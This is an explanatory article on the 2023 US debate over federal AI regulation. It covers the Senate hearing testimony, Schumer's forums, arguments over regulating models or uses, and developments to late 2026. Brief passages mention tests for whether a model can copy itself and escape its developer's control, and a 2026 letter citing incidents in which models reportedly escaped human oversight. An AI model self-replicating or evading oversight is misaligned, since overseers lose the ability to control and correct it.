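# Federal oversight of AI in the United States: the 2023 proposals and whether to regulate models or uses

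## How federal oversight of AI became a question in 2023

Federal oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States consists of the statutes, agencies and presidential orders that control how companies build and use AI. At the start of 2023 there was little of it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request, in November 2022, and within months Congress was holding hearings on what the government should do. Senators, the White House, AI companies and their critics spent 2023 arguing over whether to regulate at all, which instruments to use, and whether rules should apply to the models themselves or only to particular uses of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Congress had still enacted no broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI as of June 2025.

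### Models, developers and uses

ChatGPT runs on a general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that companies build into many products. Harris (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for members of Congress, explained that companies train such models on massive amounts of data, largely from public internet sites, until the models can answer a typed prompt with human-like text. The same model can draft a contract, write computer code or answer a question about drug interactions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

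The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to a particular use. The official transcript of a May 2023 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains a simple example: OpenAI developed GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, and Be My Eyes, a service for visually impaired people, deployed GPT-4 to help its users navigate their surroundings. One company can hold both roles, as OpenAI does when it offers ChatGPT. (In ordinary speech, and in some of the 2023 testimony, a "developer" is also a programmer who builds an app on somebody else's model. In the regulatory sense that programmer is usually closer to a deployer.)

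Suppose an employer buys software that uses a general-purpose model to rank job applicants. A use-based rule would make the employer, and perhaps the software vendor, test the ranking for racial bias, whichever model the software used. A model-based rule would apply to the company that trained the model. It might require that company to check before release whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, even if every customer used the model only to rank job applicants. Congress could pass both kinds of law. A use-based law would need to list the uses it covers, and a model-based law would need to define which models it covers, because a duty on every model would apply to student projects as well as GPT-4.

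### The law at the start of 2023

Before 2023, Congress's AI laws mostly concerned the government's own research and use of the technology. The broadest statute that Harris lists, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, directed research and evaluation at federal science agencies. Two others, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, dealt with AI programmes inside federal agencies. In the 2021–2022 Congress, members introduced at least 75 bills that dealt wholly or partly with AI, and six became law. The next Congress had introduced at least 40 more by June 2023 and enacted none.

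No federal AI statute regulated the private companies that trained or sold models. They were subject to general laws written without AI in mind. The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whatever technology the business uses. Civil rights statutes forbid discrimination in hiring, housing and lending, and a bank is still responsible if it discriminates through software. These laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, and mostly to whoever deployed the system. No general federal rule required developers to test models before release or report their test results. The country also had no comprehensive privacy law to govern the personal data that companies train on.

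Two federal documents addressed AI directly, but neither was binding. The White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Its five principles are safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that build or use AI. Its four headings are govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation assigns responsibility for the system, works out whom it could affect, tests it, and acts on the results.

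### The hearing of 16 May 2023

On 16 May 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law heard testimony from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. Most of the later debate over federal regulation starts from one of their three positions.

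Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software trained on his speeches had cloned his voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then said Congress had failed to act on social media in time, and senators of both parties returned to that failure all morning. Their usual example was Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

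Altman suggested that the government require licensing and testing for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed him on where the threshold would fall. Altman answered that the easiest measure would be the amount of computing that goes into a model, though lawmakers would have to revise the number as algorithms improved. He preferred to set the threshold by what a model can do, and gave two examples off the cuff: manipulating a person's behaviour or beliefs, and helping to create novel biological agents. Start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules.

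He also told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and not for what models could do that day. By that account, licensing would not yet have applied to anything OpenAI sold. His own examples fit this badly, because earlier that morning he had named the power of existing models to persuade and manipulate as one of his greatest concerns, and a threshold based on persuasion might already have covered GPT-4.

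Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. IBM calls this precision regulation, and she described four parts. The strictest rules would apply to the uses that pose the greatest risk to people. The government would define which uses count as high-risk. Consumers would know when they were dealing with an AI system and could ask for a person instead. Companies with high-risk uses would assess the impact of their systems, including testing for bias, and attest that they had done so. She called the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, very consistent with this approach because it sorts AI by risk. She saw no need for a new agency, since existing regulators had authority in their own fields and waiting for a new one could delay rules against present harms. When Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that those regulators lacked money and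 many of the legal powers they would need, she agreed.

Marcus took his model from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medicines before companies may sell them. A company would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system's benefits outweigh its harms, and outside scientists would examine it. He was most concerned about reach, and thought a company should have to satisfy somebody independent before giving a product to 100 million people. An agency with the power to recall products would continue to review them after release. He gave the example of Auto-GPT, a program that let a model use the internet and write source code. Outsiders built it within weeks of OpenAI's release of plug-ins for ChatGPT. Marcus wanted an external agency to ask about the cybersecurity risks of such a product before its release. He favoured a Cabinet-level body in Washington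 and eventually an international one, but admitted that designing agencies was not his field.

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, made the hearing's best-remembered comparison, between AI and nuclear power. He said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which governs construction. He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI. Altman agreed at once, and Marcus supported an agency. Montgomery opposed one, but when Graham asked whether companies should need a licence to produce these tools, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes". Graham did not defend the comparison. A reactor has one purpose and a hazard that engineers can describe in advance, which is not obviously true of a general-purpose model.

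John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it anyway and do damage, and that some part of the AI community could, deliberately or not, use the technology to kill everyone. He then asked each witness for two or three specific reforms in plain English. Montgomery proposed disclosure of training data and model performance, a definition of the highest-risk uses, and impact assessments. Kennedy repeatedly interrupted her to ask what she meant. Marcus named the FDA-like review, the monitoring agency, and public money for research on trustworthy AI. Altman, whose list was the most concrete, proposed a licensing agency, tests for dangerous capabilities (for instance, whether a model can copy itself and escape the developer's control), and required audits by experts independent of both the company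 and the agency.

Hirono doubted that rules on uses alone could work. She told Montgomery that a person can ask the same tool for a joke or for something like election fraud, and she did not see how a law organised by use would treat the two differently. Her objection is strong for a chatbot, where the user chooses the purpose after the sale, but much weaker for software that screens job applicants, where the deployer has fixed the purpose beforehand. Hirono also had trouble picturing a licensing scheme for so vast a technology, and pointed out that a rule requiring labels on AI-generated images needed no licensing.

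IBM's opposition to an agency softened later in the morning. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Montgomery whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, and she said "Oh, absolutely." But she explained that Congress should make sure that it had the skills and resources to impose requirements on uses and to understand new risks, which falls short of licensing models.

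Other senators doubted that an agency would do much good. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and proposed a federal right for injured people to sue AI companies. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that without money and scientific expertise a new agency would be no match for the companies. The senators and witnesses also briefly discussed a pause in development, which Marcus had endorsed by signing an open letter in March. Altman preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length, Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical, and Booker said flatly that nobody was going to pause. All three witnesses accepted Blumenthal's principles of transparency, accountability and limits on use as a starting point, but did not commit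 to a particular law by doing so.

### Schumer's framework and the closed forums

Five weeks later, Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, tried to turn this interest into legislation. On 21 June 2023 he presented a plan, published in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, with one part on substance and one on procedure. Innovation was its guiding aim, and SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Security covered both foreign adversaries and the loss of jobs, while accountability covered harms such as biased hiring and the unpaid use of creative work. By foundations he meant democracy, above all elections. Under explainability, companies should have to give users a simple account of why a system produced an answer and where the answer came from, without having to reveal their algorithms. He conceded that even experts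 often could not say why a system answered as it did.

The framework was an agenda. Schumer asked how much federal intervention was necessary and what the right balance was between private and open systems. He did not say whether duties should fall on models or on uses, the choice that had divided the witnesses in May, or whether there should be licences or a new agency.

Schumer proposed a series of AI Insight Forums because he thought ordinary hearings, in which senators take turns of five minutes, were too slow for the subject. Experts with opposing views would sit in one room and do "years of work in a matter of months". Committees would still write the bills. Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, led the effort with him.

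The first forum met behind closed doors on 13 September 2023, with 22 invited experts, according to Michigan Public (2023). Schumer said more than 60 senators came (The Washington Times, 2023). The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Google's Sundar Pichai. In *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Schumer said he had asked everyone present whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and that every hand went up. The question was so broad that the answer settled little. At the forum, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licences that other companies favoured, the same disagreement that had arisen in May.

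Members of both parties complained about the guest list and the secrecy. Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech", and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the organisers had barred the press. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, estimated the attendees' combined wealth at $550 billion and doubted that such a gathering could represent the public. Civil rights and labour groups did attend. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, the only academic invited, said she had tried to draw attention to harms already happening.

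Eight more forums followed, on subjects that included the workforce, privacy, elections, copyright, "doomsday scenarios" and national security (Fortune, 2023). Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 13 trade unionists among the 127 people who attended the first seven forums. At the eighth, Schumer asked each participant to estimate the probability of doom from artificial general intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said afterwards that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Russell had himself taken a side as a leading signatory of the March letter, and outsiders cannot check his tally because the session was private.

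The series of nine forums ended on 6 December 2023, and Rounds said it was now up to the committees to act. A week earlier, Young had said that he had expected more disagreement about the role of government. The four senators published a policy roadmap in May 2024. Swipe Insight's *US Senate AI Group Releases Roadmap for AI Policy* (2024), a summary of the roadmap, reports that more than 150 people attended the forums.

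### The main proposals of 2023

The table lists the proposals that shaped the debate. Besides bills, they include testimony, an open letter, and the companies' July commitments, which had no legal force.

| Date (2023) | Sponsor | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| March | Signatories of an open letter, including Musk, Russell and Marcus | Six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May | Senators Klobuchar, Booker and Bennet; Representative Clarke | Disclaimers on AI-generated political advertisements |
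| May | Senators Bennet and Welch | New federal commission for digital platforms |
| 16 May | Altman, OpenAI | Licences and tests for models above a capability threshold |
| 16 May | Montgomery, IBM | Precision regulation of high-risk uses |
| 16 May | Marcus | FDA-like safety review before mass release |
| 16 May | Senator Hawley | Federal right to sue AI companies |
| 21 June | Senator Schumer | SAFE Innovation framework and expert forums |
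| July | White House and seven AI companies | Voluntary commitments on testing and security |
| September | Senators Blumenthal and Hawley | Licensing authority with power to audit high-risk systems |
| October | Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar and Tillis | Draft NO FAKES Act against unauthorised digital replicas of people |
| 30 October | President Biden | Executive Order 14110, including reports to government on the largest models |

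### Chronology, October 2023 to December 2026

- **30 October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **November 2023:** The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute, which is to test frontier models.
- **6 December 2023:** The last two Insight Forums meet.
- **May 2024:** Schumer's group of four senators publishes its roadmap.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a state bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models.
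- **20 January 2025:** President Donald Trump returns to office and revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **1 July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower California law on frontier models.
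- **December 2025:** Trump signs an order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. New York enacts the RAISE Act, its own law on frontier models.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win both chambers of Congress, as Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert (2026), in *Democrats Win the US House, Senate as Voters Deliver a Strong Rebuke*, reported for the Associated Press. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, gave the party at least 54 Senate seats and, on an Associated Press estimate, about 255 in the House.
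- **December 2026:** The outgoing Congress, with Republican majorities in both chambers, is still in office. Democrats take control in January 2027, with Trump in the White House.

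## Arguments for and against federal action

Altman, Montgomery and Marcus disagreed about how to regulate AI, but all three wanted Congress to pass a law. Others thought Congress should not pass one, or at least not yet. The arguments on both sides apply to any new binding duty on private companies, whether it covers models or uses, and most of them are much older than ChatGPT.

### Why the market might not be enough

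A company that sells access to a model and the customer who buys it can each look after their own interests, but the sale may also harm people who had no say in it. Economists call such harm an externality. For example, a swindler might use voice-cloning software to imitate a woman's son and empty her bank account. The software company and the swindler both profit, but she took no part in the sale. Neither the buyer nor the seller pays for harm to outsiders, so neither will spend enough on preventing it. Supporters of regulation conclude that a public authority has to make them pay for the harm or take care to prevent it.

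In his opening statement at the May hearing, Blumenthal listed impersonation fraud, housing discrimination and the harassment of women, and called the loss of millions of jobs perhaps the biggest nightmare (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Job losses fit the argument less well than fraud does, because economists do not usually count them as a market failure. A worker whose employer buys cheaper software loses income, but customers may gain from lower prices. Such losses may be a good reason for retraining or unemployment insurance, neither of which regulates AI.

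The most extreme risk raised in the debate was human extinction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading developers among the signatories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. No leader of Meta signed. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed in all. The statement was good evidence that many people who built the technology took the danger seriously. But it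 gave no probability, did not explain how extinction might happen and proposed no law, so a signatory could consistently oppose every bill then before Congress.

A week later Marc Andreessen (2023), who co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error. *Why AI Will Save the World* argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that a thing which is not alive has no goals. The claim about goals was weak, because a program can pursue an objective, and do damage in the process, without being alive. Andreessen also asked what observation could prove the fear wrong, which was fair because the statement had offered nothing to test. He agreed that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm, which would also fall on outsiders.

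The best reply to the externality argument is that the law already holds those who cause harm responsible, through criminal penalties and lawsuits. This works when the police can find the culprit and the culprit can pay. It works badly for harm on the scale the signatories had in mind, because a company can lose no more than it owns. By September 2026, supporters of regulation could also cite incidents as well as forecasts. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations pointed to incidents that summer in which they said models had escaped human oversight.

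Buyers cannot judge a model's safety for themselves. A law firm can tell whether a model drafts a decent contract, but not whether it would help someone make a pathogen or how hard the developer looked for that risk. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before its release, partly with outside experts, but no law gave customers or officials a way to check the work. If buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will not pay extra for care, and careful developers cannot recover what it costs them. Blumenthal therefore wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access.

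In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already proposed professional codes, voluntary audits and industry standards as another source of information. He called these soft law, meaning norms that set expectations but are not directly enforced by governments. An opponent of regulation can add that officials know less about a model than its developer does. That is a good reason to keep officials from writing detailed technical standards, but a poor reason to excuse developers from disclosure. The 2026 letter's signatories acknowledged that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency, but objected that it went only as far as the companies allowed. Although the signatories were campaigners, their objection is hard to answer because the developer with the worst test results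 has the most reason to keep them private.

Competition makes both problems worse. Suppose two developers each have a model ready but could spend another three months testing it. Neither loses ground if both wait, but a developer that waits alone loses customers to the other. Each does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that makes every developer wait removes the penalty for waiting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, warns that developers under such pressure might discover a risk and release the system anyway. In aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, by contrast, liability and oversight make a safety failure extremely expensive.

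The example assumes that customers punish delay more than they punish accidents. Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, counted reputation among the forces that keep developers careful. He is probably right when a faulty product hurts its buyers, but reputation is a weaker check when the product hurts other people. In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up, according to Ortutay and Sanders's (2026) Associated Press report, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Firms that wanted to be careful but would lose customers by slowing down alone would make such a call, but so would large firms that hoped regulation would keep out smaller rivals.

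### The disputed lesson of social media

The senators' regret over social media amounted to an argument for acting sooner on AI, because harms had spread while Congress waited and AI was moving faster. Durbin mentioned that the Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved four bills on the online abuse of children just the week before, after almost two decades of delay.

Thierer drew the opposite lesson from the same history. In his March 2023 paper, he credited American dominance of the internet to three decisions made in the 1990s. The Clinton administration opened the network to commerce, Congress passed Section 230, and the White House published a framework in 1997 under which the private sector would lead. He noted that by 2021 the digital economy had a gross output of $3.70 trillion and accounted for 10.3 percent of gross domestic product and 8.0 million jobs. These figures do not show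 how much of the industry's size is due to light regulation. Showing that would require a comparison with a similar country or sector that regulated more. The figures also leave out the harms that the senators were complaining about.

Both sides overlook that Congress legislated early on the internet. It enacted Section 230 in 1996, before today's large social media companies existed. By 2023, senators of both parties regretted how much the law protected those companies but had not managed to replace it. This history supports the view that Congress should pay attention early, but it also shows that early laws can go wrong as well as late ones, and that the choice of rule matters at least as much as the date.

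The delay Blumenthal feared did occur. The Senate was still drafting a framework for AI when the signatories of the September 2026 letter wrote to it, more than three years after his hearing.

### Why a law might do more harm than good

Thierer described a choice between two defaults. Under the precautionary principle, as he defined it, the law treats a new product as harmful until its maker proves it safe. Under permissionless innovation, people may build and sell what they like until someone shows that it does harm. His argument works best against licensing. Many of the 2023 proposals fit neither default, because a company that must publish its test results or tell customers they are talking to a machine can still release its product when it chooses.

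Thierer's main historical evidence was the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones. In the 1950s its licensing policies, which favoured local stations, kept DuMont from becoming a national television network, and viewers waited some 30 years for a fourth network. In 1959 an economist proposed that the commission auction radio frequencies instead of assigning them. The commission ridiculed the idea, and adopted auctions only in the 1990s. Thierer asked readers to imagine that the FCC had also regulated computers and decided that only machines with vacuum tubes served the public interest.

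The general argument rests on what Thierer called the pacing problem, which is that technology changes quickly while agencies take months or years to write a rule. Regulators can only write from what they know when they start, so by the time a rule takes effect it may apply to a product that is no longer sold, while protecting the companies that have learned to comply with it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, renewed the case against technology-specific statutes, arguing that the urge to legislate is usually stronger than the justification for it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is a closer precedent than television. It made it a crime to exceed one's authorised access to a computer, and courts disagreed over whether that covered an employee who searched a work database for private reasons until the Supreme Court decided in 2021 that it did not.

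These examples are strongest as evidence against rules that specify a technical design or grant exclusive rights. A general duty to test for dangerous behaviour and report the results should stay useful for longer. *Key Takeaways from “Enabling Principles for AI Governance”*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also makes a case for starting early even if the first rules are poor. It recommends that regulators begin with present problems and revise their rules often, because the practice will prepare them for systems whose risks nobody yet understands well. Biden's 2023 executive order lasted less than 15 months, which gives little support to the fear that early rules will become locked in. But a president can revoke an executive order alone, and a statute would be much harder to remove.

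Opponents also stressed the cost of compliance. They argued that a rule that delays a useful product harms the people who would have used it, and that these people rarely know what they missed. Andreessen expected AI to help create medicines, raise wages and improve nearly every activity that depends on intelligence, so he considered developing it a moral obligation. Thierer complained that regulators consider worst-case hypotheticals without counting these lost benefits.

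The burden of a rule depends heavily on the developer's resources. A $2 million testing programme would add 2 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run, but would consume most of the money of a start-up that had raised $3 million. This is a strong argument for exempting small developers but a much weaker one for exempting everybody. Another reply, from Blumenthal, was that safeguards build the public trust that sales depend on. Neither side estimated what a particular AI rule would cost or save. Events since 2023 have not settled the matter, because no broad federal statute is in force.

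The opponents' most urgent argument concerned competition with China. Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the single greatest risk of the technology. He believed that the Communist Party wanted AI for authoritarian control of China's population and would export that system. He concluded that the United States should develop AI as fast as it could, following the example of Ronald Reagan's competition with the Soviet Union. Thierer argued on commercial grounds that developers move to whichever country treats them best. The full argument depends on three premises: that a lead in AI brings power over other countries, that China would use this power badly, and that federal rules would slow American developers more than Chinese rules slow Chinese developers.

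The premise about relative speed is the weakest, because China also regulates its own developers. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for many services offered to the public and impose controls on content. Some American rules could even protect a lead, for instance by requiring developers to guard their models against theft. Winning a race also would not remove a danger that the technology poses no matter who builds it.

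In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, although Congress had passed no law to slow American developers. This weakened the claim that leaving companies alone would secure a large lead. But for anyone who accepts the argument's other premises, a smaller lead strengthens the case against any delay. In autumn 2026 Trump was still resisting a slowdown because of concern about China.

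Members of Congress were among those who complained that it lacks expertise. Durbin told the May hearing that the Senate's record on fast-moving technology was humbling, because its founders had created it to slow things down. Thierer added that partisanship had stopped even popular technology bills. Their pessimism proved accurate, since no broad law followed. But treating a lack of expertise as a reason not to legislate would also rule out drug regulation. Congress cannot judge the safety of a drug either, so it gave the task to the FDA and pays experts to do it. The federal government has also gained some AI expertise since 2023 through CAISI, whose staff test frontier models, though only by agreement with the developers.

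Opponents also argued that existing law was enough. Hacking, bank theft, terrorism and making a biological weapon are already crimes, and Andreessen wrote that he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that was still legal, and that Congress could ban one if someone found it. He wanted the government to use AI for defence, and suggested countering faked videos with cryptographic signatures, which let people verify who made a video. Thierer relied on consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts, but accepted that some further rules to prevent harm in advance might eventually become necessary.

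This argument is persuasive for deliberate crimes that the police can solve. It is weaker for accidents and for biological attacks, where punishing the attacker afterwards does not help the people killed. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download also cannot recall the copies the way a carmaker recalls faulty cars. Andreessen's own remedy for a newly discovered bad use is a ban, which is also a form of federal action and quite close to the use-based regulation that IBM wanted.

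### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of this dispute repeats an argument that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge thought that society seldom has both the knowledge of a technology's harm and the power to change the technology. Early on, a government could change it easily but does not know what to change. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). Collingridge gave the example of the car, whose design a government could have changed without much trouble in 1908, when nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the pollution, but cities, jobs and fuel supplies depended on the car as it was. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law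 review article, explains that interest groups also form around a successful product and resist controls on it.

Opponents of early AI regulation stress one half of the Collingridge dilemma, that regulators know too little about a technology when it is new, while supporters stress the other half, that regulators lose the power to control it if they wait. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, regards the dilemma as a version of his pacing problem with a built-in bias towards early control. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of markets in which private regulators compete to oversee AI, warns that governments may learn little about new capabilities until the technology is entrenched. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses the dilemma to argue for timely regulation and notes that Collingridge never thought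 it insurmountable.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a reason to prefer acting too early over acting too late. When harm can spread quickly, the case for strong intervention may weaken as knowledge improves, because the intervention stops working in the meantime. Closing a border can keep a disease out, but does little once the disease is everywhere. The comparison is useful, but it overstates what regulators know about AI, since they understand how infections spread and have much less experience of how an AI failure would.

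Collingridge advised people to prefer "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little expense. Croy objected that this advice assumes the knowledge Collingridge said nobody had. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring cars for air pollution, so nobody could have said how much to pay for the ability to correct the mistake. Croy's answer to this problem was that knowledge comes by degrees, and that the electric car of 1990 was far more predictable than the petrol car of 1908.

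On that view, the dilemma helps to rank the ways the federal government could act, but it cannot show whether the government should act. A duty to report test results would give regulators knowledge they lack, and Congress could repeal it without much disruption if the results proved unremarkable. A licensing system would be harder to repeal because it creates officials and licence holders with an interest in keeping it. Doing nothing is easy to correct if the likely harms are small and gradual, but impossible if one of them is a catastrophe.

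### Public opinion and changes of position

The public leans towards caution. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The survey was conducted online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was too fast, by 76 percent to 54 percent.

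Answers about the government's priorities are better evidence of support for a law than views about speed. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this about protecting workers. About half said it about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, so the opponents' best argument in Washington carried less weight with the public. However, respondents could call a goal important without giving anything up for it. Trust in politicians was low. On AI, 23 percent trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job.

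For comparison, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in May 2023 in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. Its press release omitted the question's wording and the sample size. The two figures show that worry was widespread in both years, but they cannot show whether it grew because they come from different questions.

Some participants changed their positions. In April 2023 Thierer doubted that Congress could pass much on AI and looked to soft law to fill the gap. A year later he told a House subcommittee that the country needed a national framework for AI, building on the internet policy of the 1990s. He still wanted light regulation, but now wanted Congress to provide for it. Company leaders moved from asking for licences on future models to asking for a slowdown, and in November 2026 Amodei outlined legislation to bring one about.

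The campaigners' demands became much more specific after 2023. Company executives signed that year's extinction statement, which contained no policy proposals. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, ARI and its allies asked for safety standards that the government would set and enforce, mandatory audits by independent evaluators, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, but no AI company. This range of groups suggests that the demand had spread beyond specialists in AI risk, though it does not show how many senators agreed.

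Trump's language changed within weeks. On 14 September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). By early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

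Trump had stopped dismissing the risk, at least in public, but had not accepted binding rules as the remedy. His position matters for the next Congress because the Democratic majorities will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A law with binding standards will therefore require either his signature or many Republican votes.

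## Rules for particular uses of AI

Regulating uses of AI would change American law less than regulating models would, because federal law already governs hiring, lending and housing regardless of the tools a company uses. The difficulty is dividing responsibility among the companies that contribute to a single decision. Suppose a retail chain buys software that ranks job applicants, and the vendor built that software on a general-purpose model it rents from a large developer. The model scores each application against the job description, and the chain's managers see the candidates with the highest scores. The chain is plainly a deployer, but the vendor is not quite a deployer or a developer, so a law has to specify the vendor's duties.

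### IBM's precision regulation

Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, compared AI to a wrench. People use wrenches to build both desks and aeroplanes, but aeroplanes have their own safety rules. IBM wanted Congress to regulate AI in the same way, according to its use.

Under precision regulation, the same model would be subject to few rules in a chatbot that recommends restaurants and strict ones in the hiring software. The vendor could learn which rules applied from the official definition of high-risk uses before it built anything. IBM suggested judging risk partly by how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. The transparency element would require that applicants be told about the software, and the impact assessment would cover bias in its rankings. IBM also wanted deployers to keep monitoring and retesting the most sensitive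 systems.

IBM's position was not purely use-based. Montgomery wanted developers to disclose information about training data and model performance, and she did not tie these disclosures to a particular use. In written answers after the hearing, Montgomery (2023) said that rules should target whoever is best equipped to fix a problem. For discrimination, IBM thought this was usually the company that owned the system, according to American Banker's *How would new regulations on advanced AI affect banks*. IBM sells AI mainly to other businesses, so many of these duties would have fallen on its customers. In a later presentation, *From Principles to Practice*, IBM asked for both creators and deployers to be accountable, each in its own context, and still opposed licensing.

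The wrench analogy works well for hiring software, whose purpose is fixed before anyone uses it, but it leaves out defects in the wrench itself. A wrench that slips because its maker used bad steel will slip on both desks and aeroplanes, and only the maker can correct the fault for every customer.

### The laws that already apply

On 25 April 2023, three weeks before IBM testified, the heads of the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) announced that they already had authority over many uses of AI. Chopra, Clarke and colleagues gave examples from each body in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. The CFPB had told lenders that they must still explain why they refuse credit, and that a model's complexity or novelty is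 no defence. The Justice Department had argued in court that the Fair Housing Act covers software that screens tenants. The EEOC, which enforces the law against job discrimination, had explained how disability law applies to hiring software. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said in an FTC press release that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

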